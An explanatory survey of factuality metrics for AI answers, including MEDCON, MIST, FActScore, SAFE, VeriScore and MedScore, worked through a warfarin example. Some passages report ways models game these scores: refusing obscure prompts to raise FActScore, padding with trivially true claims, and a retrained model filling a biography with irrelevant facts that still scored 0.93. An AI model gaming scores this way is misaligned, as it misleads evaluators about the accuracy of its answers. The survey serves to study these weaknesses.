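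A factuality metric can use a knowledge base such as UMLS as a vocabulary, to identify phrases that name the same thing, or as evidence, to check whether a claim about that thing is true. MEDCON uses UMLS only as a vocabulary and ignores the relations it records.

Suppose the expert in the warfarin example had mistakenly written "Warfarin is indicated in pregnancy" as the reference. If MEDCON found only the concepts of warfarin and pregnancy in that sentence, each answer would get the same score as before. A score that used UMLS as evidence would not depend on the expert's sentence.

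Because MEDCON ignores relations, it also treats "penicillin caused the rash" and "penicillin cured the rash" as identical, since both mention penicillin and a rash. Yim and colleagues state in a footnote that MEDCON also leaves out *assertion status*, which is whether a text presents something as present, absent or uncertain. Clinical notes depend heavily on this information. In one line of the original ACI-BENCH material, a patient "denies ear pain, hearing loss, or discharge" and "endorses nasal congestion from allergies". Swapping the two verbs would give the patient three symptoms they do not have and remove the one they do, without changing the MEDCON score.

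Descriptions of MEDCON do not always make this limit clear. *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control* (2025), which used MEDCON to score hospital discharge documents, describes it as a measure of "clinical relevance and correctness". "Relevance" is a fair description, but MEDCON does not establish correctness because it cannot distinguish a denied symptom from a reported one. *MedGEN-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of medical answers, reports and images, avoids keyword-style matching of clinical facts because such matching cannot reliably represent assertion status, severity, or the location of a problem, including which side of the body it is on.

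### MEDCON on the warfarin answers

The reference, "Warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy", should contain two concepts that pass the filter: warfarin, a drug, and pregnancy, which UMLS treats as a function of the body and which therefore falls under physiology. "Contraindicated" expresses a judgement about a treatment, so it probably belongs to the group for concepts and ideas, which MEDCON leaves out. If QuickUMLS finds the expected concepts and no others, the scores are:

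| Answer | Concepts kept | Precision | Recall | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, reworded) | warfarin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B (false) | warfarin, pregnancy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C (true, with an added fact) | warfarin, pregnancy, vitamin K | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The false answer gets a perfect score. Answer C loses points because it mentions vitamin K, which is not in the reference. It would lose just as many if its second sentence had falsely named vitamin C instead.

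Answer A does badly because it mentions "pregnant women" and not "pregnancy", and MEDCON removes concepts that UMLS groups under living beings. CISMeF's *Pregnant People*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms, gives "pregnant women" as a synonym and lists two UMLS types for the concept, "Population Group" and "Patient or Disabled Group", which both belong to that group. The separation between "pregnant women" and "pregnancy" has more to do with cataloguing than with medicine. *Pregnant People* in the National Library of Medicine's subject headings covers pregnant people as cultural, psychological or sociological entities, and the library used the heading "Pregnancy" for them until 2002.

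QuickUMLS might instead match the single word "pregnant" after the filter has excluded the longer phrase. That would not necessarily help, because UMLS has separate concepts for "pregnant" and "pregnancy". If QuickUMLS assigned the word to the "pregnant" concept, one of Answer A's two concepts would match and its score would fall to 0.50. If it assigned the word to "pregnancy", the score would rise to 1.00, the same as the false answer's.

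The scores in the table also depend on the assumption about "contraindicated". If the filter kept a concept for that word but not for "indicated", B would fall to 0.80, C would rise to 0.86 and A would fall to 0.50. C would then narrowly beat B, but only because B would be scored as missing a concept. B's score would still not reflect that it contradicts the reference, and Answer A, which is true, would still come last.

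### MIST: partial credit for related concepts

MEDCON treats two concepts as either identical or completely different. Ben Abacha and colleagues give annotators an example that shows why this can be a problem: "Back pain stopped 8 days ago" and "Low back pain started 8 years ago". Back pain and low back pain are separate concepts in UMLS, so if the program picks the longest name that fits, MEDCON gives the pair a score of zero. If both sentences said "low back pain", the score would be 1, even though the two larger differences would remain, namely whether the pain started or stopped and how long ago.

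MIST, which Ben Abacha and colleagues proposed in the same study, fixes the first of these faults by giving partial credit. It represents each concept by an embedding, as BERTScore does for tokens, but a model learns these embeddings from the concepts and relations in the UMLS graph instead of from ordinary text. During training, a second model generates plausible false triples, and the first learns to distinguish them from true ones. Concepts with similar connections in the graph tend to have similar embeddings.

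To score a note, MIST finds the concepts in both texts with two recognisers, scispaCy and MedCAT, and compares their embeddings by cosine. The published formula, with *G* and *R* again standing for the concepts in the generated text and in the reference, is:

MIST = (1/|*R*|) Σ_{*c* ∈ *G*} max_{*r* ∈ *R*} cos(**v**_*c*, **v**_*r*)

Here **v** is a concept's embedding. The formula takes the similarity between each concept in the generated text and its closest concept in the reference, adds up these similarities, and divides the sum by the number of concepts in the reference.

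The paper calls MIST recall-oriented, but the formula does not quite fit that description. A measure of recall would start from each concept in the *reference* and look for the closest one in the generated text:

(1/|*R*|) Σ_{*r* ∈ *R*} max_{*c* ∈ *G*} cos(**v**_*c*, **v**_*r*)

If vitamin K has a similarity of 0.6 to warfarin, the published formula gives Answer C a score of (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.3, which is more than a perfect match should get. With this formula, a text could keep raising its score by adding related concepts. The recall version gives exactly 1. The published formula probably has the two sets the wrong way round.

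In the recall version, MIST improves on MEDCON for both true answers. Answer C no longer loses points for its extra fact. Answer A may get partial credit for "pregnant women", since the description of MIST includes no filter that would remove it. If the similarity between "pregnant women" and "pregnancy" were 0.8, Answer A would score 0.9. But Answer B still scores 1, because it contains both of the reference's concepts.

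Because MIST ignores extra concepts, it also ignores invented ones. Across three collections of notes and summaries, MIST had an average correlation of 0.55 with factual recall but only 0.07 with factual precision. This is a serious weakness for a factuality score, although MIST could still be useful for finding omissions. Ben Abacha and colleagues also tested combinations of MIST with other scores. One combination puts MIST, the recall version of ROUGE-1, and BERTScore on a common scale and averages them.

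MIST uses the relations in UMLS only when learning the embeddings. It does not extract the stated relation when it scores an answer, so the embeddings of warfarin and pregnancy are the same whether the answer uses "indicated" or "contraindicated".

The same study used UMLS in a simpler way to adapt BERTScore. Its MedBERTScore identifies words with a medical meaning and gives them twice the weight of other words. This reduces the influence of stock phrases but does not change how BERTScore matches words.

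### Comparing what the texts say about each concept

A score has to compare statements, not just the concepts in them, to detect that Answer B contradicts the reference. *RadGraph F1*, a score for radiology reports, does this to some extent. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) describes it as extracting entities and the relations between them from the two texts and calculating an F1 for the overlap. This could distinguish two reports that mention the same finding in different parts of the lung. But *MedGEN-Bench* leaves RadGraph F1 out of its general comparison because researchers developed and validated the score for chest X-ray reports.

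*imapScore* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to answers to medical questions. It uses GPT-4 to turn the question, the human answer and the generated answer into a structure called an *imap*, which has three parts: what the person wants to know, the conditions that apply, and the information the answer gives. Each part consists of term-value pairs. GPT-4 then compares the corresponding pairs, with the help of a medical knowledge graph when the two texts use different names for the same thing.

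For the warfarin question, the reference might yield the term "use of warfarin in pregnancy" with the value "contraindicated". Answer B would yield the same term with the value "indicated", so the comparison can detect a contradiction that MEDCON counts as a perfect match. GPT-4 can also match "should not take" in Answer A to "contraindicated", which means much the same. Of the scores in this section, imapScore is therefore best able to rank A above B.

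Wang and colleagues tested the score on a new set of medical questions and answers that people had rated. The score agreed with the ratings more closely than existing metrics did, and adding imaps to those metrics improved them. The same team built both the score and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The method also lacks one advantage of MEDCON, whose string matching finds the same concepts every time. If GPT-4 misses a condition or attaches a value to the wrong term, the error carries over into the score.

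imapScore uses its knowledge graph as a vocabulary, just as MEDCON uses UMLS. The graph can help establish that two terms match, but the human answer still determines which value is correct. In the warfarin example, the human answer does not mention vitamin K, so imapScore cannot confirm the second sentence of Answer C. MEDCON, MIST and RadGraph F1 have the same limitation, and none of the four can score an answer to a question that has no reference answer.

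## The share of supported claims: FActScore and its successors

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the share of an answer's atomic claims that a knowledge source supports, without needing a reference answer. Many later scores use the same approach and differ mainly in how they split the text and where the evidence comes from.

### The definition

Let *A* be the list of atomic claims in an answer *y*, and let *C* be the knowledge source. The answer's score is its factual precision:

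*f*(*y*) = (claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (all claims in *A*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Every answer has the same weight, whatever its length. Suppose a model writes one answer with 5 claims, all supported, and another with 45 claims, of which 27 are supported. The answers score 100% and 60%, so the model scores 80%, although the source supports only 32 of its 50 claims (64%).

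FActScore excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims. The published program departs from the formula by penalising answers with fewer than ten claims, as Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedScore*. Two FActScores are comparable only if both studies kept this penalty or both removed it.

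The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical answers meet them less well. If a model added nine true statements about warfarin to Answer B, "Warfarin is indicated in pregnancy", the text would score 90% despite its dangerous first sentence.

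Trusted sources can disagree, so Min and colleagues check claims against one chosen source. A claim missing from that source counts as an error even if it is true. Of 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT made about little-known people, 3 had support elsewhere on the web.

### The human study of 2023

Min and colleagues first calculated the score by hand. They selected 183 people with Wikipedia pages, of varied nationalities, professions and degrees of fame, and asked three systems for a biography of each: InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model), ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI. InstructGPT drafted the list of claims for each biography, and freelancers corrected it. Other freelancers then checked the claims against English Wikipedia. For a tenth of the biographies, two people checked the claims independently.

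| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score if a refusal counted as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

All three systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the biographies as test material. For example, *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the 183 ChatGPT biographies to test a program that corrects factual errors.

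ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for biographies of the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest this is likely because basic facts such as nationality come first and are common in training text, and because an early mistake can lead to others.

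PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. To find out why it didn't, Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In 7 cases, including the one about Julia Faye and *Cleopatra*, the annotator had to read a whole page and notice that something was missing. Another 5 claims were subjective, often because PerplexityAI had copied a journalist's praise as fact. The annotators had made a mistake in 3 cases. One of the remaining two claims was irrelevant, and Wikipedia was wrong about the other.

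The study also tested the assumption that whether a source supports a claim is not open to debate. When two annotators disagreed, the claim was genuinely debatable in about 70% of cases. One such claim was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, since he had produced a music video but was not known as a producer. Disagreements were rare overall, so the assumption seems reasonable for biographies. It is harder to defend for medical advice, where much depends on the patient.

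### The automatic version

The automatic version of FActScore has three steps and an optional fourth. First, InstructGPT splits the biography into claims, which Min and colleagues found close enough to human ones to use without correction. For each claim, a search program selects the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A language model is then given the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and its answer decides whether the claim counts as supported.

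The optional check uses a model that fills in missing words by drawing on the text of the source. The program hides each token of the claim in turn, calculates the probability the model gives that token, and averages these probabilities. A claim counts as supported only if the first model labels it true and the average is high enough. This can correct for bias in the first model. For example, the first model labelled the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" true, apparently because of the name, although a Wikipedia passage describes him as a Canadian architect. The optional check rejected the claim.

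Min and colleagues compared several variants with the human labels, using either ChatGPT or a small version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions to judge the claims. The first three columns of figures below show the gap in percentage points between the estimated and human FActScores, so lower is better. The last three show F1 scores for finding individual unsupported claims, so higher is better.

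| Variant | Average: InstructGPT | Average: ChatGPT | Average: PerplexityAI | Claims: InstructGPT | Claims: ChatGPT | Claims: PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA, no passages | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| LLaMA with passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA with passages and second check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
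| ChatGPT, no passages | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages and second check | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

The paper's abstract gives an error rate of less than 2%. This holds when each system is scored with the variant that works best for it, but no single variant stayed below 2 points for all three systems. Someone scoring a new model does not know in advance which variant will suit it, so Min and colleagues recommend running two and reporting how well the two agree.

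The table also shows that an average can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. LLaMA with passages estimated PerplexityAI's score to within 0.1 points, but its F1 on single claims was only 51.1. It wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected, so the errors cancelled out. Even random guessing came within 7.5 points of InstructGPT's score, because that score was close to 50%. ChatGPT with passages judged single claims most accurately for all three systems, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, so its averages for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were too high.

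Errors of this size may not matter much for ranking models. Min and colleagues used two variants of the estimator to score biographies written by 12 models and by people, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. The estimator was much weaker at judging single claims, which a developer must do accurately to flag a particular false sentence for a reader.

Most of the mistakes began with the search. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave with retrieved passages, 70% occurred because no passage contained direct evidence, and 17% because an irrelevant passage misled the model. Another 7% involved claims that made no sense out of context. Only one mistake had no such explanation, since the model had the right passage. Later systems have therefore changed where they search and how they word the claims.

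### SAFE: claims that stand alone

FActScore's splitting method can produce claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". This causes little trouble when the program searches only one person's page, but a search of the whole web needs the person's name. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a step in which a language model rewrites each claim to stand alone. Here it would replace "His" with the name of the actor, Lanny Flaherty. Another step removes claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE then looks for evidence with Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on a much wider range of subjects.

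*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE's relevance check sometimes removes claims worth checking and that its extra steps are slow. Processing 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. The original version may have been faster, since *HalluLens* (2025) reports that SAFE's developers used the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo.

SAFE also inherited FActScore's tendency to split text too finely. From a sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena, it extracted four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, but if the ranking is wrong, the answer still earns credit for saying that the museum is a place. From another text, SAFE extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". Such trivially true claims raise the score of almost any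 text, especially those that SAFE splits most finely.

### VeriScore: only claims that a source could settle

Song and colleagues instead propose VeriScore, which leaves out statements that no source could confirm or refute. FActScore and SAFE extract claims from everything, including opinions, examples and comparisons. One answer in the study compared a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. A program that looks for evidence of the cape will find none and lower the answer's score.

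VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*, which describe "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as times and places. These claims can be longer than FActScore's. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" remains one claim, and the evidence has to support the founder, the year and the place. Song and colleagues argue that some statements lose their meaning if split further. Their example is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting it into the claims that Johnson was impeached and that impeachment is for serious misconduct leaves out the precedent.

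The extraction program gives a language model one sentence of the answer at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and for question answering also the question. This context allows the model to replace pronouns as it extracts the claims, so SAFE's separate rewriting step is unnecessary. The program then searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results. A language model uses their titles and short excerpts to classify whether they support the claim.

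Three people compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their 360 judgements. The setup gave VeriScore some advantage, because the raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. Still, VeriScore clearly distinguishes factual text from other kinds, finding 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and only 0.03 in short stories.

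Annotators also checked 320 extracted claims by hand, each against ten search results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%, while the evidence for the remaining 42% was missing or mixed. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category. A claim that VeriScore labels unsupported has therefore usually not been shown to be false.

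Like SAFE, VeriScore combines factual precision with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains, so its scores are not directly comparable with FActScores. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Another successor, FactReasoner, changes the last step by considering all claims and passages together, whereas FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore judge each claim separately. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain, each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts with a high probability, such as 0.99. A language model estimates which passages support or contradict each claim or one another, and the program then updates each claim's probability. A claim above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one still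 at exactly 0.5 as unverified. This relaxes FActScore's assumption that the source never conflicts with itself, because a passage that contradicts several reliable ones loses influence.

### Medical answers and MedScore

Huang and colleagues found that FActScore's splitting method works badly on the advice, sympathy, questions and conditions in doctors' replies to patients. Biographies, by contrast, consist mostly of plain statements about one person. From a reply in which a doctor mentioned talking to a colleague, the method extracted "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source can confirm. From a reply that opened with a joke, it extracted "The question is considered cute".

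Conditional sentences can cause worse errors. One reply told a patient that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might suggest a specialist who knew the tests better. GPT-4o mini, following FActScore's instructions, dropped the condition and split the sentence into three claims. One was "The tests are rare", another called them uncommon, and the third was "They may recommend that you see a specialist."

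The answer did not describe the tests as rare or uncommon. If they are routine, two of the three claims are false, and the answer loses most of its score for statements it did not contain. The claim about the specialist has lost its condition, so it now appears to apply to every patient, and it is no longer clear what "they" refers to. A verifier could check every claim correctly and still give the original sentence the wrong score.

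MedScore tries to prevent this with a better prompt, which describes the common mistakes and includes eight worked examples from medical answers. The model receives each sentence in context and has to keep conditions attached to the claims they limit, skip sympathy and anecdotes, and turn instructions into statements. For example, "Take ibuprofen for your pain" becomes a statement that ibuprofen relieves pain, which is easier to compare with a textbook.

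Huang and colleagues compared the methods on two collections. AskDocsAI contains 300 replies that verified doctors wrote on Reddit and a language model then expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. PUMA contains health answers by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer, AskDocsAI | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims, AskDocsAI | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
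| Claims per answer, PUMA | 13.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Answers with no claims, PUMA | 0% | 10.1% | 53.7% |

Nearly every AskDocsAI answer should contain some checkable medical information, so the 14.7% for VeriScore mostly represents missed claims. The PUMA figures are harder to interpret because some of those answers may contain nothing to check. FActScore always finds claims, but many are useless. In an early hand check for the 2025 preprint, only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of 39 for MedScore and 9 of 10 for VeriScore. The check covered only three answers, too few for reliable percentages, but it fits the general pattern that FActScore extracts too much from medical text and VeriScore too little. Huang and colleagues developed MedScore on AskDocsAI, so its good results there are less surprising than those on PUMA.

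Newer systems suggest that careful splitting can keep such errors small. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments. The reviewers found problems in 11 of them, most often a slight change of meaning. They found no invented or omitted claims. After they corrected the faulty splits by hand, the scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

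To remove some of the remaining errors, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends checking every extracted claim against the original sentence and discarding any it does not support. With one splitting method, this filter removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 claims. It would catch "The tests are rare", but it cannot restore a claim that the splitting program missed. The study also found that FActScore changes with the splitting method, and that methods that produce higher scores do not necessarily produce better claims.

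### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting makes each check simpler, but every extra claim is another chance for the splitting program or the search to make a mistake. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) measured the net effect by having programs judge texts as supported or unsupported, first whole and then split, and comparing the verdicts with human labels. The figures below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of a program's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%. WiCE is a third splitting method, and AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to compare claims with evidence.

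| Texts and verifier | Whole text | Split by VeriScore | Split by WiCE | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the short Wikipedia claims, splitting slightly helped the weak verifier in two of three cases and always hurt the stronger one. On the longer ChatGPT answers, splitting made little difference to MiniCheck's balanced accuracy, although F1 rose from 48 to about 68. FActScore's method, which produces the most claims, hurt the stronger verifiers most.

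Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*ₒ and the split claims have a lower complexity *k*_d. Let *e* be the probability that a single search goes wrong, and let *E* be the combined error from splitting and from all the searches that the claims require. Splitting then changes accuracy by:

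*A*(*k*_d)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*ₒ)(1 − *e*)

Suppose that searches go wrong 5% of the time. A weak verifier that is right about 90% of short claims but only 70% of long texts gains from splitting as long as *E* is below about 26%. A strong verifier, with 92% and 88%, gains only if *E* is below about 9%. (These figures are illustrative, since the study did not measure the two kinds of error separately.)

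An experiment with Bing Chat answers supports the model. Hu and colleagues combined one to nine sentences into a text and told GPT-4o to split it into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. At every length, F1 was highest with no more claims than sentences. With FActScore's much finer splitting, Min and colleagues counted over four claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT.

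These results do not transfer directly to FActScore, because Hu and colleagues combined the claims into one verdict on the whole text, using an average that a single low value can pull down sharply. In a FActScore with 35 claims, one wrong verdict changes the result by less than 3 percentage points. The experiments are better evidence of which claims a verifier can judge reliably than of how far off the final percentage will be.

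The study also classified the splitting errors. FActScore's method tended to break simple facts into redundant or ambiguous pieces, and VeriScore's tended to leave out context. For example, one text stated that the success of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, would depend on several factors. FActScore's method produced the vague claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", while VeriScore's dropped the statement. When GPT-4o checked the claims for such errors and revised them accordingly, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 for FActScore's method, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier.

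Other studies mostly agree that splitting is not always worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the verifier, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialised models. Because splitting also raised the cost two to four times, the paper advised against it until the benefit was clear. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some verifiers work best on claims larger than FActScore's, and trained a small model to choose a better size.

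In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into smaller ones improved accuracy only when the verifier received separate evidence for each, and repeating the original claim's evidence sometimes lowered accuracy. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all search separately for each claim, which is the better approach if the searches find the right passages.

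Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was left whole, the verifier often accepted it on evidence for only some of its parts. In medicine, a verifier could accept a statement containing a wrong dose because the evidence supports the diagnosis. A score that reports a share of claims also requires some splitting, because it needs separate claims to count.

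### The warfarin answers

FActScore handles the warfarin example better than the similarity scores do. Suppose the knowledge source is a drug guide which states that warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy and that it blocks the recycling of vitamin K. Suppose also that the search finds both passages and the language model reads them correctly. Answers A and B each contain one claim, and Answer C contains two.

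| Case | A (true, reworded) | B (false) | C (true, with an added fact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim for each statement | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| The guide does not mention vitamin K | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The program adds "Warfarin is a drug" to each list | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

In the first case, both true answers get full marks and the false one gets zero. Answer A no longer loses points for its wording, nor does Answer C for including a fact that the expert left out. The other two cases show that the scores can get worse even when every verdict is correct. If the guide does not mention vitamin K, the true Answer C loses half its score. If the program extracts a trivial claim from each answer, as SAFE did with Longwood House, the false answer's score rises to 0.50.

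The second sentence of Answer C, "It blocks vitamin K recycling", also needs rewriting before the search. SAFE and VeriScore would replace "It" with "Warfarin", but FActScore's method might leave the pronoun in place. A search with the pronoun could still succeed if restricted to the page on warfarin, but a search of the whole web might return passages about another drug.

VeriScore could fail on Answer A, "Pregnant women should not take warfarin", because the sentence is worded as advice and VeriScore's instructions are to ignore advice. If the program extracts no claims, the answer scores zero, the same as the false Answer B. MedScore instead instructs the model to turn medical advice into a statement that a source can support.

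## What a count of supported claims leaves out

A program can extract and check every claim in an answer correctly and still give the answer a misleading score. The share of supported claims does not measure how much of the subject the answer covers, whether its claims address the question, how much each claim matters, or how the claims fit together. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these gaps, but most of them add another judgement that can be wrong.

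### Short answers and the choice of *K*

SAFE and VeriScore discourage very short answers by combining precision with a rough measure of recall. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *T* the number of all its claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

*P* = *S*/*T*, *R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

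The choice of *K* can determine which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a short answer makes 4 claims, all supported, and a long answer makes 30, of which 24 are supported. The short answer has a precision of 1.00 and the long one has a precision of 0.80. If *K* is 20, the short answer has a recall of 4/20 and an F1@*K* of 0.33, while the long one has full recall and scores 0.89. If *K* is 4, the short answer scores 1.00 and the long one still scores 0.89. They tie when *K* is 5.

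For each type of prompt, Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the tested models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower and so makes full recall easier to reach. Under either rule, adding a model that writes long answers to the test can lower the scores of all the others. *FactAlign* (2024) points out that the formula assumes the user wants a certain amount of information. This is reasonable for a biography, but someone who asks whether a pregnant woman can take warfarin may want only one sentence.

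In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of *K* affects scores. They retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods that aim to make models more factual, and scored the results with VeriScore. *K* for biographies ranged from 5 to 29, depending on which models they included when calculating the median. Raising *K* from 5 to 29 lowered the original model's F1@*K* from 0.442 to 0.331, although its answers stayed the same. By comparison, in the main results, where *K* was 20, the retrained models that wrote full-length biographies scored within about 0.05 of the original.

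Still, F1@*K* does give low scores to answers that are accurate only because they are short. One of the five methods, called FAITH but unrelated to the medical score of that name, produced biographies of about three words. They had the highest precision of any method, 0.374, but contained only 0.4 supported claims on average, and their F1@*K* was about 0.04. On general instructions, the same model's precision was 0.101, because most of its answers contained no claims and the program scored those as zero. Without those answers, its precision would have been 0.781.

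### Recall against a list of facts

F1@*K* counts supported claims regardless of which facts they state, so twenty trivial facts can earn full recall. Measuring factual recall properly requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain and a way to decide whether a given answer covers each one.

LongRecall, by Ardestani and colleagues, makes that decision in steps. It splits the reference and the answer into self-contained facts and looks for likely matches, first by similar wording and then by similar embeddings. A language model then checks whether the candidates imply the reference fact. On a test where each question has a list of short answers, its F1 for identifying matches was 0.86 using Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 0.52 when the same model received all the facts in a single prompt. On paragraphs about specialist subjects, F1 was 0.53 with the stepwise method and 0.42 with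 the single prompt. Long medical answers resemble those paragraphs more than lists, so recall figures for them need some caution.

Recall matters a great deal in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists had rated the benefit or harm of thousands of possible actions. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A score that measures only precision cannot detect an omission, because there is no claim to check.

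### True claims that do not answer the question

VeriScore counts any claim that the search results support, even if it has nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one retrained model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore counted claims such as "Garden designers consider the soil type when designing gardens" as supported. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality, calculated as *S*/(*T* + 1), although it contained no facts about Suarez. This score was also part of the training reward, so training could encourage such filler. VeriScore can also count the same fact twice if the extracted list repeats it in slightly different words.

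Among the models that wrote at length, between 178 and 223 of each model's 490 biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

To correct for this, Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and gave no credit for the irrelevant ones. For models that wrote long answers, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. The true effect is probably smaller. Two people checked a sample of the labels, and where they agreed, the labels were correct for 99% of the claims marked relevant but only 55% of those marked irrelevant. Song and colleagues had left a relevance check out of VeriScore partly because the one in SAFE removed claims worth checking, and Amatya and colleagues' filter seems to have the same fault.

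Relevance is also partly a matter of taste. The people who checked the labels had instructions to mark a claim irrelevant if it "adds detail that was not asked for". By that rule, the sentence about vitamin K in Answer C, the true warfarin answer with an added fact, is irrelevant. Giving it no credit would lower the answer's score from 1.00 to 0.50, even though the sentence is true and many readers would find it useful.

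### How far scores depend on the way they are measured

Amatya and colleagues also changed other parts of the scoring while leaving the models' answers as they were:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing credit for irrelevant claims | Precision fell by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions |
| Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | Precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of methods changed |
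| Raising *K* for biographies from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@*K* fell from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Running the scoring program a second time | Fewer than half of the answers produced an identical list of claims |
| Using a different model to grade short answers | Up to a third of the grades changed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions |

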